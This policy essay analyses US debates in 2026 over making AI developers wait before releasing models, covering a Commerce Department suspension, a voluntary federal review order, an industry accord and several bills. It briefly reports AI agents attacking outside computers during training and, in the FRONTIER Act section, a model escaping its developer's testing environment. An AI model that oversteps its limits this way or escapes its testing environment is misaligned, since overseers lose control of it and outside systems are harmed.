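The damage to foreign customers' trust could last longer. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Gordon that companies and governments would explore models from outside the United States until Washington explained its criteria. MacCarthy argues that other countries will now be reluctant to give up Chinese models when American ones "might vanish overnight". Their comments support the argument about losing customers to China, but Triolo and MacCarthy describe a fear of losing a model already in use, which is different from having to wait for a new one.

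Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a day it had displaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for front-end coding, the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Wire China. Fable 5 had launched 37 days earlier, but customers had been able to use it for only about 18 of them. Opponents of a waiting period can fairly say that, in front-end coding, a hold of under three weeks took up about half the time Fable 5 had before a Chinese rival beat it.

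It's much harder to argue that the suspension helped Moonshot build K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it was almost certainly in training before 12 June. If Moonshot was also learning from Fable 5's outputs, the suspension would have cut off its access to them. K3 would presumably have beaten Fable 5 at front-end coding even if Fable 5 had stayed on sale.

### Holding back features instead of models

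OpenAI held back only some of GPT-6 Astra's abilities when it began releasing the model on 3 September. Two days earlier, it had classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber danger, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers. It planned to widen access gradually but set no date for lifting the restriction.

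Anthropic had made a similar choice about biology. It launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked a very broad range of biological questions, then spent several weeks narrowing it. Anthropic said that holding back the whole model until the filter was ready would have delayed access for everyone by "weeks or months".

In terms of the break-even rule, restricting a feature replaces a small loss for every user with a larger one for a few, such as biologists or security engineers. This is often a good trade, but it depends on the filter working and isn't possible for open-weight models.

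OpenAI also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks in August, after its agents had attacked outside computers. That pause is relevant to the claim that safety rules slow the development of better models. The release holds concern what happens when customers get a finished model late. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep developing new models during those holds, so they can't show what would happen if a wait delayed the next generation.

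### An unplanned hold or a fixed clock

| Hold | Who imposed it | How long it lasted | Who had access meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023 | Chinese regulators | Three to six months | The developers |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Nine weeks until the public got Fable 5 | Selected companies and institutions |
| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department | 18 days | No customers |
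| Claude Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | 14 days for the first approved users | No customers |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Five weeks at most | About 20 partners |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities | OpenAI | No fixed end | A small group of testers |

Customers did not know at the start of any of these holds when it would end, so some of the harm may have come from the uncertainty rather than the length of the delay. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that such reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research, because OpenAI might hesitate to launch its next model. He also expected Anthropic and the government to settle within 48 hours.

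FutureSearch estimated that the suspension reduced the chance of Anthropic's share sale happening before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It also moved its latest plausible date for the sale more than ten months later, to April 2028. It attributed both changes to the risk that the government could switch off the company's main product at short notice, which Anthropic would have to explain to regulators and investors. A 30-day wait that applied to every model would be much easier to explain.

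Supporters of a window can use this point, and the companies have come close to making it themselves. Anthropic called for a "durable, transparent process" with equal rules for all frontier developers, and OpenAI called for a "repeatable process". *Fable's Return and Fallout* questions whether governments should intervene at all, but says that if they do, the process should be predictable. Legislators had similar complaints. In a letter to Commerce on 18 June, House members wrote that the action raised questions about American competitiveness (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies.

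Predictability has a price, because a window applies to every covered model while a sudden hold affects only some. Let *p* be the chance that the government suddenly holds a given model, and *m* the average length of a hold in days. A day without a product that customers already rely on is probably worse than a day's wait for a new one, so let *k* be the number of days of waiting that do as much harm as one day of withdrawal. If the window puts an end to sudden holds, it leaves a developer better off when

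max(0, *W* − *T*) < *p* × *m* × *k*.

The only full suspension on record lasted 18 days, so the table uses 18 days for *m*. The table shows how likely a sudden hold would have to be before a developer should prefer the window.

| Window | Added delay | Chance needed if *k* = 1 | Chance needed if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, with 40 days of testing left | 0 days | Any | Any |
| 45 days, with 40 days of testing left | 5 days | 28% | 9% |
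| 60 days, with 40 days of testing left | 20 days | Never better | 37% |
| 30 days, with no testing left | 30 days | Never better | 56% |

A developer that tests for a long time should prefer a short waiting period to even a small risk of another letter like Lutnick's. A developer that tests very little would usually do better to risk a sudden hold, unless it expected such holds to be common or very disruptive. They were common in June 2026, when the government intervened in the main launches of both Anthropic and OpenAI within 17 days.

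The table also relies on the assumption that the government won't act against a model once the window closes. Fable 5 had already been through government testing when Commerce intervened. Unless a new law limited the use of export controls, officials could let a review end on day 30 without objecting, then send an "is informed" letter on day 33. The developer would have waited and still faced uncertainty. Congress could forbid further action against a reviewed model unless new evidence appeared. But Amazon's report was arguably new evidence, so the letter of 12 June might have been allowed even under that rule.

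## How a 90-day federal review became a voluntary 30 days

Ten days before the Commerce Department sent Anthropic that letter, President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any authority to license AI models. A draft from May had given the government up to 90 days with a model, and David Sacks celebrated because the signed order cut that to 30. Press accounts disagree about whether the draft would have required developers to take part, so it isn't clear whether Sacks had stopped a mandatory waiting period or only shortened a voluntary review.

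### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting. Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, report that the two men warned the executives about the model's cyber risks. The order also grew out of a framework the White House cyber office was developing to test the AI that government bodies use. One of the two sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said this work had begun before Mythos came out.

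On 4 May The New York Times reported that the administration was considering compulsory oversight of models before release, according to Citizen Digital's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). Officials had not agreed on what that oversight would involve. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them.

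Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, then suggested an approval system like the one for drugs. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) took her post as a sign that such a system was unlikely.

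On 19 May the White House began describing a milder order to the industry. Developers would submit certain models to a voluntary review up to 90 days before release, according to E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, call that draft about as modest as a federal intervention in frontier AI could be.

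Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*.

### What the signed order asks for

Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, privately on 2 June. The Federal Register published the official text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order concerns the government's own defences, such as a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. Section 3 covers the testing of new models.

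Section 3 applies only to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA sets the threshold with a classified benchmark, after consulting other officials. Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't check for themselves whether a model qualifies, but they can ask. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would presumably fall outside the order. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill, by contrast, would have the NSA test for that danger.

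Under the order, the government asks the developer of a qualifying model for access "for a period of up to 30 days", so a developer could offer five days and still comply. The order also doesn't require the developer to wait for the testers to finish or to act on what they find.

The order's 30-day period comes before the date the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", meaning outside organisations that get it early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. Many news reports instead describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 August and to the public on 1 September, the full 30 days of government access would start on 2 July, 61 days before the public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

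Developers would choose those partners together with the government. *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a law firm article on Mondaq, notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. Officials could therefore have some say over who gets a model first, even though the order gives them no authority to stop its release.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials can't cite section 3 as their authority for a licence, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. Commerce could therefore impose a licence on Fable 5 under export law without contradicting the order's text. Sacks's claim that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, reported by NewsBusters, goes further than the clause does.

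### Whether the 90 days were ever compulsory

On the day of the cancelled signing, Quartz (2026) reported that the order would have required companies to show the government their models before release. The Record later described the 90 days as "mandated". The University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, apparently a reposted news article, also calls the earlier proposal a requirement.

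The leaked draft contradicts all three. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the whole text, which sets up a "voluntary framework" with access for up to 90 days. The draft already contains the disclaimer about licensing, word for word. Sources also called it voluntary when they described it to E&E News before the cancellation and to CyberScoop on the day it was cancelled.

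*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences between the draft and final orders. The final order cuts the period from 90 days to 30, and it brings in the Secretary of Commerce, where the draft went straight to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce agency. The other changes are matters of wording, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government".

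TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), citing The New York Times, gives the earlier period as 14 to 90 days, but the leaked draft sets no minimum. The range may combine two negotiating positions. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported that one version of the order set a period of up to 90 days, while some companies preferred a shorter one, such as 14.

The reports of a compulsory review may reflect older plans. Officials had considered a draft that required early access, according to sources in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*, and some wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. The same sources said that by 21 May the draft contained only voluntary vetting.

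| Version | Must developers take part? | Longest access | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans reported in early May | Yes, in some versions | Unknown | Officials disagreed |
| Draft of 21 May | No | 90 days | None |
| Order of 2 June | No | 30 days | None |

Between 21 May and 2 June, the administration shortened the review period it was requesting. It may have dropped a compulsory review some weeks earlier, but that review would not necessarily have included an objection window. If officials had to be shown a model but couldn't block its release, the policy would have been closer to Warner's July bill.

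### How much the race argument explains

The race argument explains the cancellation better than it explains the final order. Sacks contacted Trump the day before the signing or that morning, depending on the account. He argued that companies were already cooperating, and that a federal review could slow them down and help China. Trump then gave reporters much the same reason. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls.

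There are other explanations. Gizmodo relays a Politico report that Trump cancelled because the top chief executives couldn't attend and were sending deputies. A source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks's case was only partly about China. He also feared that voluntary testing would work like a licence and that a later administration would make it compulsory, and neither fear depends on competition from China.

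In the earlier example of a developer with 40 days of its own testing left, a 90-day review adds 50 days and a 30-day review adds none. Those 50 days could matter if a Chinese rival were close behind. But 90 days was only the maximum in the May draft, so the developer could already have offered 30. The cut mattered mainly if companies expected officials to treat the maximum as normal and resent anyone who offered less.

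Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that the longer period would have put companies that took part at a real disadvantage, since they would have released later than those that didn't. They also doubt that CAISI could have handled the work, citing a three-month period in which companies released six models. But they think the cyber threat was serious enough to justify the delay.

Companies had other reasons for wanting a shorter period. According to The Washington Times (2026), they feared that a long one would disrupt product schedules or stop them from sharing models with allied governments that run their own tests. A company could object to a disrupted schedule without being worried about Chinese competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the May draft, while Musk and Zuckerberg, who run competing companies, opposed it.

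Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* gives Sacks much of the credit for the final terms. One source told Axios that Sacks secured the 30 days and a voluntary framework while others pushed to make it mandatory. A source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause on licensing.

The leaked draft already made the review voluntary and included the clause, so Sacks can't have added either after the cancellation. He may have won them earlier, or defended them when officials reopened the question. Kahn reports that Sacks attended briefings on the order that week and indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. Of the terms Axios credits to Sacks, only the shorter period appears to be new in the June text.

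A lack of legal authority explains the voluntary form at least as well. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a new or existing law to rely on, and that courts would have blocked the attempt. The order invokes no such law. A condition on government contracts might have been easier to defend, but it would have bound only companies that wanted the contracts. The lack of a statute can't explain the cut to 30 days, though, because a president can request a voluntary 90-day review without one.

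Wiles and Bessent favoured letting companies voluntarily show the government their models first, according to TechCentral.ie. War Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, one of his senior officials, were more worried about misuse, and a White House official said they wanted to stop the technology "ending up in China". So rivalry with China was an argument for controlling models as well as for releasing them quickly. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were also fighting over who should run the tests. That dispute may have led to the second change to the draft, which gave the Commerce Secretary a role.

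Trump also faced pressure to regulate the industry. More than 60 conservative figures, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had urged him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. Senior aides then persuaded Trump that he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, according to the University of Georgia article.

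The race argument probably didn't persuade Trump that any federal review would be too harmful, because he signed almost the same text 12 days later. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks might have won the battle over delay but "lost the war". The race argument probably helped to cut the 90 days to 30. There is much less evidence that it prevented a compulsory review, because the surviving draft didn't contain one.

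OpenAI published a call for compulsory testing on the day of the signing, which is also evidence that the industry was not united in resisting compulsion. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI had mixed motives, since such tests would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut some Chinese models out of the American market.

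### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The White House said it had met the deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) but didn't release the text. The text was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether companies could still share models with foreign governments, one of the industry's worries in May.

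Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended briefings on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. The executive order doesn't distinguish open models from closed ones, so the framework introduced the exemption for open models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* the next day that officials had told companies they might extend the framework to open models.

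A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September was blunter about the definition of a covered model, saying the government was telling the industry "you know what I mean".

At the August briefings, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version the public would get. This makes the government's tests more informative, but it leaves the developer with less of its own testing to do during the review. A developer with ten days of work left would release its model 20 days later if it gave the government the full 30 days and waited for them to end. A voluntary review can therefore delay a release, despite Sacks's claim that it wouldn't.

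During the review, the framework limits employees' access to the model and calls for secure storage and detailed logs. Officials from several parts of the administration participate, and no single office is in charge. None of the published accounts describes a power to object.

Companies might still find it hard to refuse if officials asked them to wait. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Chinese developers have no such wish, and the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework was never going to be the right tool for models like Kimi K3. Opponents of waiting periods can therefore make the race argument against informal pressure too. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that the administration's limits on releases could slow American innovation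 and help Chinese rivals.

Some critics reject the label "voluntary." The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order set up a compulsory approval system, and cites the Fable 5 suspension and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar argument about the framework. But the suspension and the limited launch both came before the framework, and the suspension was based on export law, not the order.

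The critics have a stronger argument about the combined effect. Under the framework, officials can learn before release what a model can do. If they dislike what they find, they can press the developer to hold it back, or they can look for another law to use against it. The executive order sets no grounds or deadline for objections and no procedure for appealing them. A developer therefore risks an informal objection without the fixed cutoff it would have if release were allowed by default once an objection window closed.

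### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

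As reported, the accord gives the government no power to object to a model and sets no notice period. An auditor might warn a company's board about a dangerous release, but the company would decide whether to wait.

The accord could still work as a checkable pledge, which can sometimes replace a law, as in the earlier example of two competing firms. The six signatories include several of the closest American rivals, and outside auditors could check compliance. But the reported terms don't set a minimum testing period, so a company could honour all of them and still release its model as soon as it was ready. Warner's September bill would have required at least 45 days of testing, but Senator Cruz blocked it on the day of the signing.

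## What stopped waiting periods in bills

No American law makes a developer wait before releasing an AI model. Most of the main federal and state bills never contained a waiting period, and a few stalled with one still in the text. None is known to have lost a waiting period between versions. This history doesn't fit well with the common explanation that opponents used the innovation and China arguments to persuade legislators to remove waiting periods from their bills.

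Proving that an argument removed a waiting period from a bill requires an earlier version with the wait, a later version without it, and evidence of why the drafters made the change. A politician's public explanation helps, but politicians often have several reasons and give the most popular one. Votes are better evidence. If a senator blocked a bill with a 45-day wait and then let the same bill through without the wait, the wait was probably why he blocked it. If he blocked both versions, he probably had another reason.

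| Bill | Wait in any known version | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Only if regulations imposed one | Lapsed when its Congress ended |
| S. 2938 (2025) | None stated | Not enacted |
| Warner's July 2026 bill | 21 days | Not enacted |
| Warner's September 2026 bill | 45 days | Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor |
| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Before two House committees |
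| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | None reported | Led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | None | Trahan is rewriting it |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | None, but a ban on unsafe release | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | None | Became law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | None, but a ban on unsafe release at first | Became law without the ban |
| Illinois SB 315 | None reported | Listed among state statutes by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors |
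| Utah HB 286 (2026) | None | Died in the state senate |

### Two bills that never came to a vote

Senator Romney introduced S. 5616 in December 2024, shortly before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so this one would have lapsed even without opposition. Romney retired from the Senate the same day.

The sponsors had already softened their plan. In April 2024, Romney and three colleagues published a framework proposing that developers obtain a licence before releasing a frontier model. The December bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, replaced the licence with an objection window, which combined a presumption of approval with a power to prohibit. The sponsors evidently cared about competition, given the bill's title, but this doesn't explain why they dropped the licence. If the innovation argument did persuade them,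 it moved them from a stricter requirement to an objection window.

Senator Hawley's S. 2938 had more time. He introduced it with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, in September 2025. The following month, Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) contrasted Hawley's approach with Senator Cruz's preference for a "light" regulatory touch. Cruz had introduced a bill that would let companies seek waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, and he told a hearing that America was in an AI race with China.

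The chairman of the Commerce Committee was making the race argument while S. 2938 stalled. But when a bill dies without action, there is little evidence of why. Congress enacts only a few per cent of the bills that members introduce, so a failure needs no special explanation. Hawley also had no waiting period to give up. According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, he described the bill as "pretty modest" and said its purpose was to keep track of national security risks.

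### Cruz's objection on the Senate floor

Warner's July bill would have given the NSA a model 21 days before release, while his September bill would have given a new AI Safety Board at least 45 days. The two bills would have created different arrangements, so the second wasn't simply a revision of the first. Still, Warner did not ask for less time after two months of talk about Kimi K3 and the Chinese threat.

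On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the second bill, which didn't yet have a number, by unanimous consent. Belmore explains that this procedure fails if any senator objects. Warner told the Senate that he had made the bill "as pared down as possible". He also said he hadn't met a senator in either party who thought Congress could do nothing.

Cruz objected, according to Roll Call. He said he shared the concerns about AI safety and was still working with Senators Thune and Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risk, but he thought Warner's bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and said federal standards must also deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China. He also said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed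 manner" and that both parties should take part.

Cruz's arguments therefore included China, although this is easy to miss in accounts that concentrate on the board's powers. He does not seem to have complained about the 45-day waiting period. If Warner had deleted only that provision, Cruz would have had nearly all the same reasons to object. The board could still have set binding standards, state laws would have stayed in force, and the Senate would still have been passing an unnumbered bill without a committee vote.

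It's harder to say what he would have done if Warner had kept the 45 days but added judges and overridden the state laws. Thune described the Republican negotiators' own bill as letting companies opt into tests before deployment, which suggests that they didn't want compulsory testing, let alone a compulsory wait. Cruz's reference to China might explain why, but it might equally have been an argument for one national rulebook, since Roll Call reports it alongside his remark about state laws.

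The vote also shows very little about the rest of the Senate, because one objection was enough. Hawley published an op-ed the same day in favour of compulsory testing before deployment, so Warner had at least one possible Republican supporter. Other leading Republicans were less interested. After lunch at the White House with Trump and the technology executives, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. When a reporter asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

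Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said the companies were heading for some of the biggest share sales in history and that he doubted they would restrain themselves at the expense of the share price. In the document they signed that day, Trump and the executives acknowledged that "over time" it might make sense to turn the companies' commitments into law.

Warner had few other ways to get a vote before the election. According to Belmore, he expected Congress to be away until after 3 November. In early September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that, according to people involved, the Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune bill was the only one with a chance before 2027. By the day of Warner's attempt, Everett and Gold reported that it was unclear whether those senators could introduce a bill before the election. The shortage of time therefore also held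 back a proposal that had no waiting period.

### The race argument in favour of a statute

Warner also cited competition with China as a reason to legislate. In August he and fellow Democrats Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff wrote to the administration about its handling of new models. According to a summary from Gillibrand's office, they warned that without a consistent policy for American models, customers would have an incentive to move to foreign ones, including Chinese ones.

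The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) calls for a "rigorous, predictable, and competitiveness-enhancing process" based in statute. The senators thought clear standards would preserve the incentive to build and use trusted American models. They didn't ask for a particular number of days, so someone could agree with the whole letter and still oppose a waiting period. But the letter shows that lawmakers concerned about American competitiveness can also support regulation, so counting speeches about China is a poor way to count its opponents.

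Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the FRONTIER Act's original sponsors, said that America could lead in AI while being honest about the risks. A model had just escaped from its developer's testing environment, and she thought that companies shouldn't keep such incidents secret. "Innovation and guardrails are not opposites," she said in a statement released by the Office of Representative Trahan, adding that America needed both to stay ahead of its adversaries.

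### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The most developed House bill reached Congress without a waiting period. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists its key provisions as transparency, audits and preemption, which means federal law would override state laws on the same subject. The list does not include a compulsory delay before every major release, which a law firm would probably have mentioned.

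Preemption caused much of the opposition to the draft, which would have frozen state AI laws for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. They feared that the industry would use it in court to strike down state measures. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

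The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). One co-chair, Josh Gottheimer, later introduced the American AI Security Act, so at least some of the resistance came from people who wanted more federal oversight.

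Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to the Office of Representative Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), they developed it as part of the same framework. The two texts share much of their vocabulary. The Office of Representative Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists definitions of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" and "independent verification organization", both of which reappear in the July bill. The clearest change was to preemption, where a clause covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting replaced the three-year freeze.

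Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks "before or when" deploying it. A developer can comply by posting the report and releasing the model at the same time. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether to deploy a model, but the Act leaves that decision to them.

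The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resolves two problems that S. 5616 left open. Letting outsiders use a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a company can bring in testers without triggering the bill's duties. Publishing the weights of a model that is already on sale counts as a substantial modification, which requires a new report. One weakness of the bill is that officials may raise its threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation but can't lower it to keep up with better training methods.

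The drafters also wrote a version of the innovation argument into the bill's central standard. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard resembles the earlier break-even rule, but it compares benefits with the risk that remains after precautions rather than testing whether a delay is worthwhile.

According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the Secretary of Commerce can still suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days and can continue only with a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order.

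Suppose an outside verifier discovered such a risk on 1 March, before release. It would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. If the Secretary issued a provisional order on 6 March and a final one when it expired, the model could be kept off the market until 19 July, or 135 days, which is longer than any of the federal waiting periods. A model that raised no such concern wouldn't have to wait at all. But only developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to retain a verifier, so the Secretary might not learn about a smaller company's model until release day.

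None of this shows that the innovation argument removed a wait from the bill. It may have convinced Obernolte or Trahan, before the bill was introduced, that a wait wasn't worth proposing. People who draft bipartisan bills naturally leave out things they expect the other side to reject. Private drafts or candid interviews could show whether that happened here, but the published texts can't. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees, so the House never voted on adding a wait.

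### What California and New York took out

California's SB 1047 is probably the bill people most often mean when they talk about industry killing AI regulation. Scott Wiener, then a state senator, introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

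SB 1047 would have banned unsafe releases, but it did not include a waiting period. A developer that believed its model was safe could have released it immediately, without asking anyone for permission, and sent its first statement of compliance to the attorney general up to 30 days after release.

Legislators weakened the bill in August 2024. They removed a proposed Frontier Model Division, narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said the amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry. The successive texts and his explanation show that industry arguments changed the bill, but none of these changes removed a waiting period.

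Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security while possibly "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He mentioned that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he didn't mention China.

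OpenAI had opposed the bill partly by arguing that it might lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. This is also a race argument, but the rivals are Texas and New York. It is much weaker against a federal rule, which would apply in every state.

SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, requires less than the earlier bill. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and publish information about a new model before or when they deploy it. Wiener's original 2025 text dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, so SB 53 never contained a ban on unsafe release for legislators to cut. They did drop a requirement for outside audits from 2030, which a later version had included. If SB 53 is seen as what survived of SB 1047, then the ban did disappear between the two bills, and the veto is the obvious reason.

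New York's RAISE Act is the clearest example of a deletion. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after its sponsors agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark for the leading technology states, an argument for uniformity, which companies had also asked for.

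Hochul signed the bill about a week after Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened some states' broadband money. A law that matched California's would be a less conspicuous target. The federal threat, industry lobbying and a real preference for uniform rules all favored matching California, and it's impossible to tell from Hochul's statement how much each one mattered.

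Less is on record about Illinois. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors list Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related state statutes their preemption clause targets. That clause covers transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the sponsors mention no state waiting period they wanted to override.

### The White House letter to Utah

A Republican White House opposed Utah's HB 286, even though the bill had a Republican sponsor and contained neither a waiting period nor a ban on unsafe release. Doug Fiefia, a state representative who had worked in sales at Google, wrote the bill. It would have required developers to publish a safety plan if they trained models using more than 10^26 operations and earned at least $500 million a year. Those with popular chatbots that children could foreseeably use would also have needed a child protection plan. Companies would have had 15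 days to report safety incidents, and whistleblowers would have had a right to sue.

On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast, a state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

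The quoted passages give no reason for the opposition, so they can't show that anyone in the White House was thinking about China. But the word "unfixable" suggests that the administration objected to Utah regulating frontier developers at all, because it could have asked the state to remove a single burdensome provision. That would fit its campaign for a single national standard. If so, a sponsor would gain nothing by leaving a waiting period out of the bill.

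In June, after the letter, Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have had other reasons to prefer him, but his support for AI regulation didn't keep most of them from backing him.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The best-known campaign money came from Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. That November it chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, as its first target. The fund's leaders said state laws like his would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership.

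This is a well-funded version of the China argument, but the bill that provoked it had no waiting period, and the legislature had passed that bill five months earlier. The spending could have affected Hochul's negotiations in December or frightened legislators elsewhere, but either effect would be hard to detect. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

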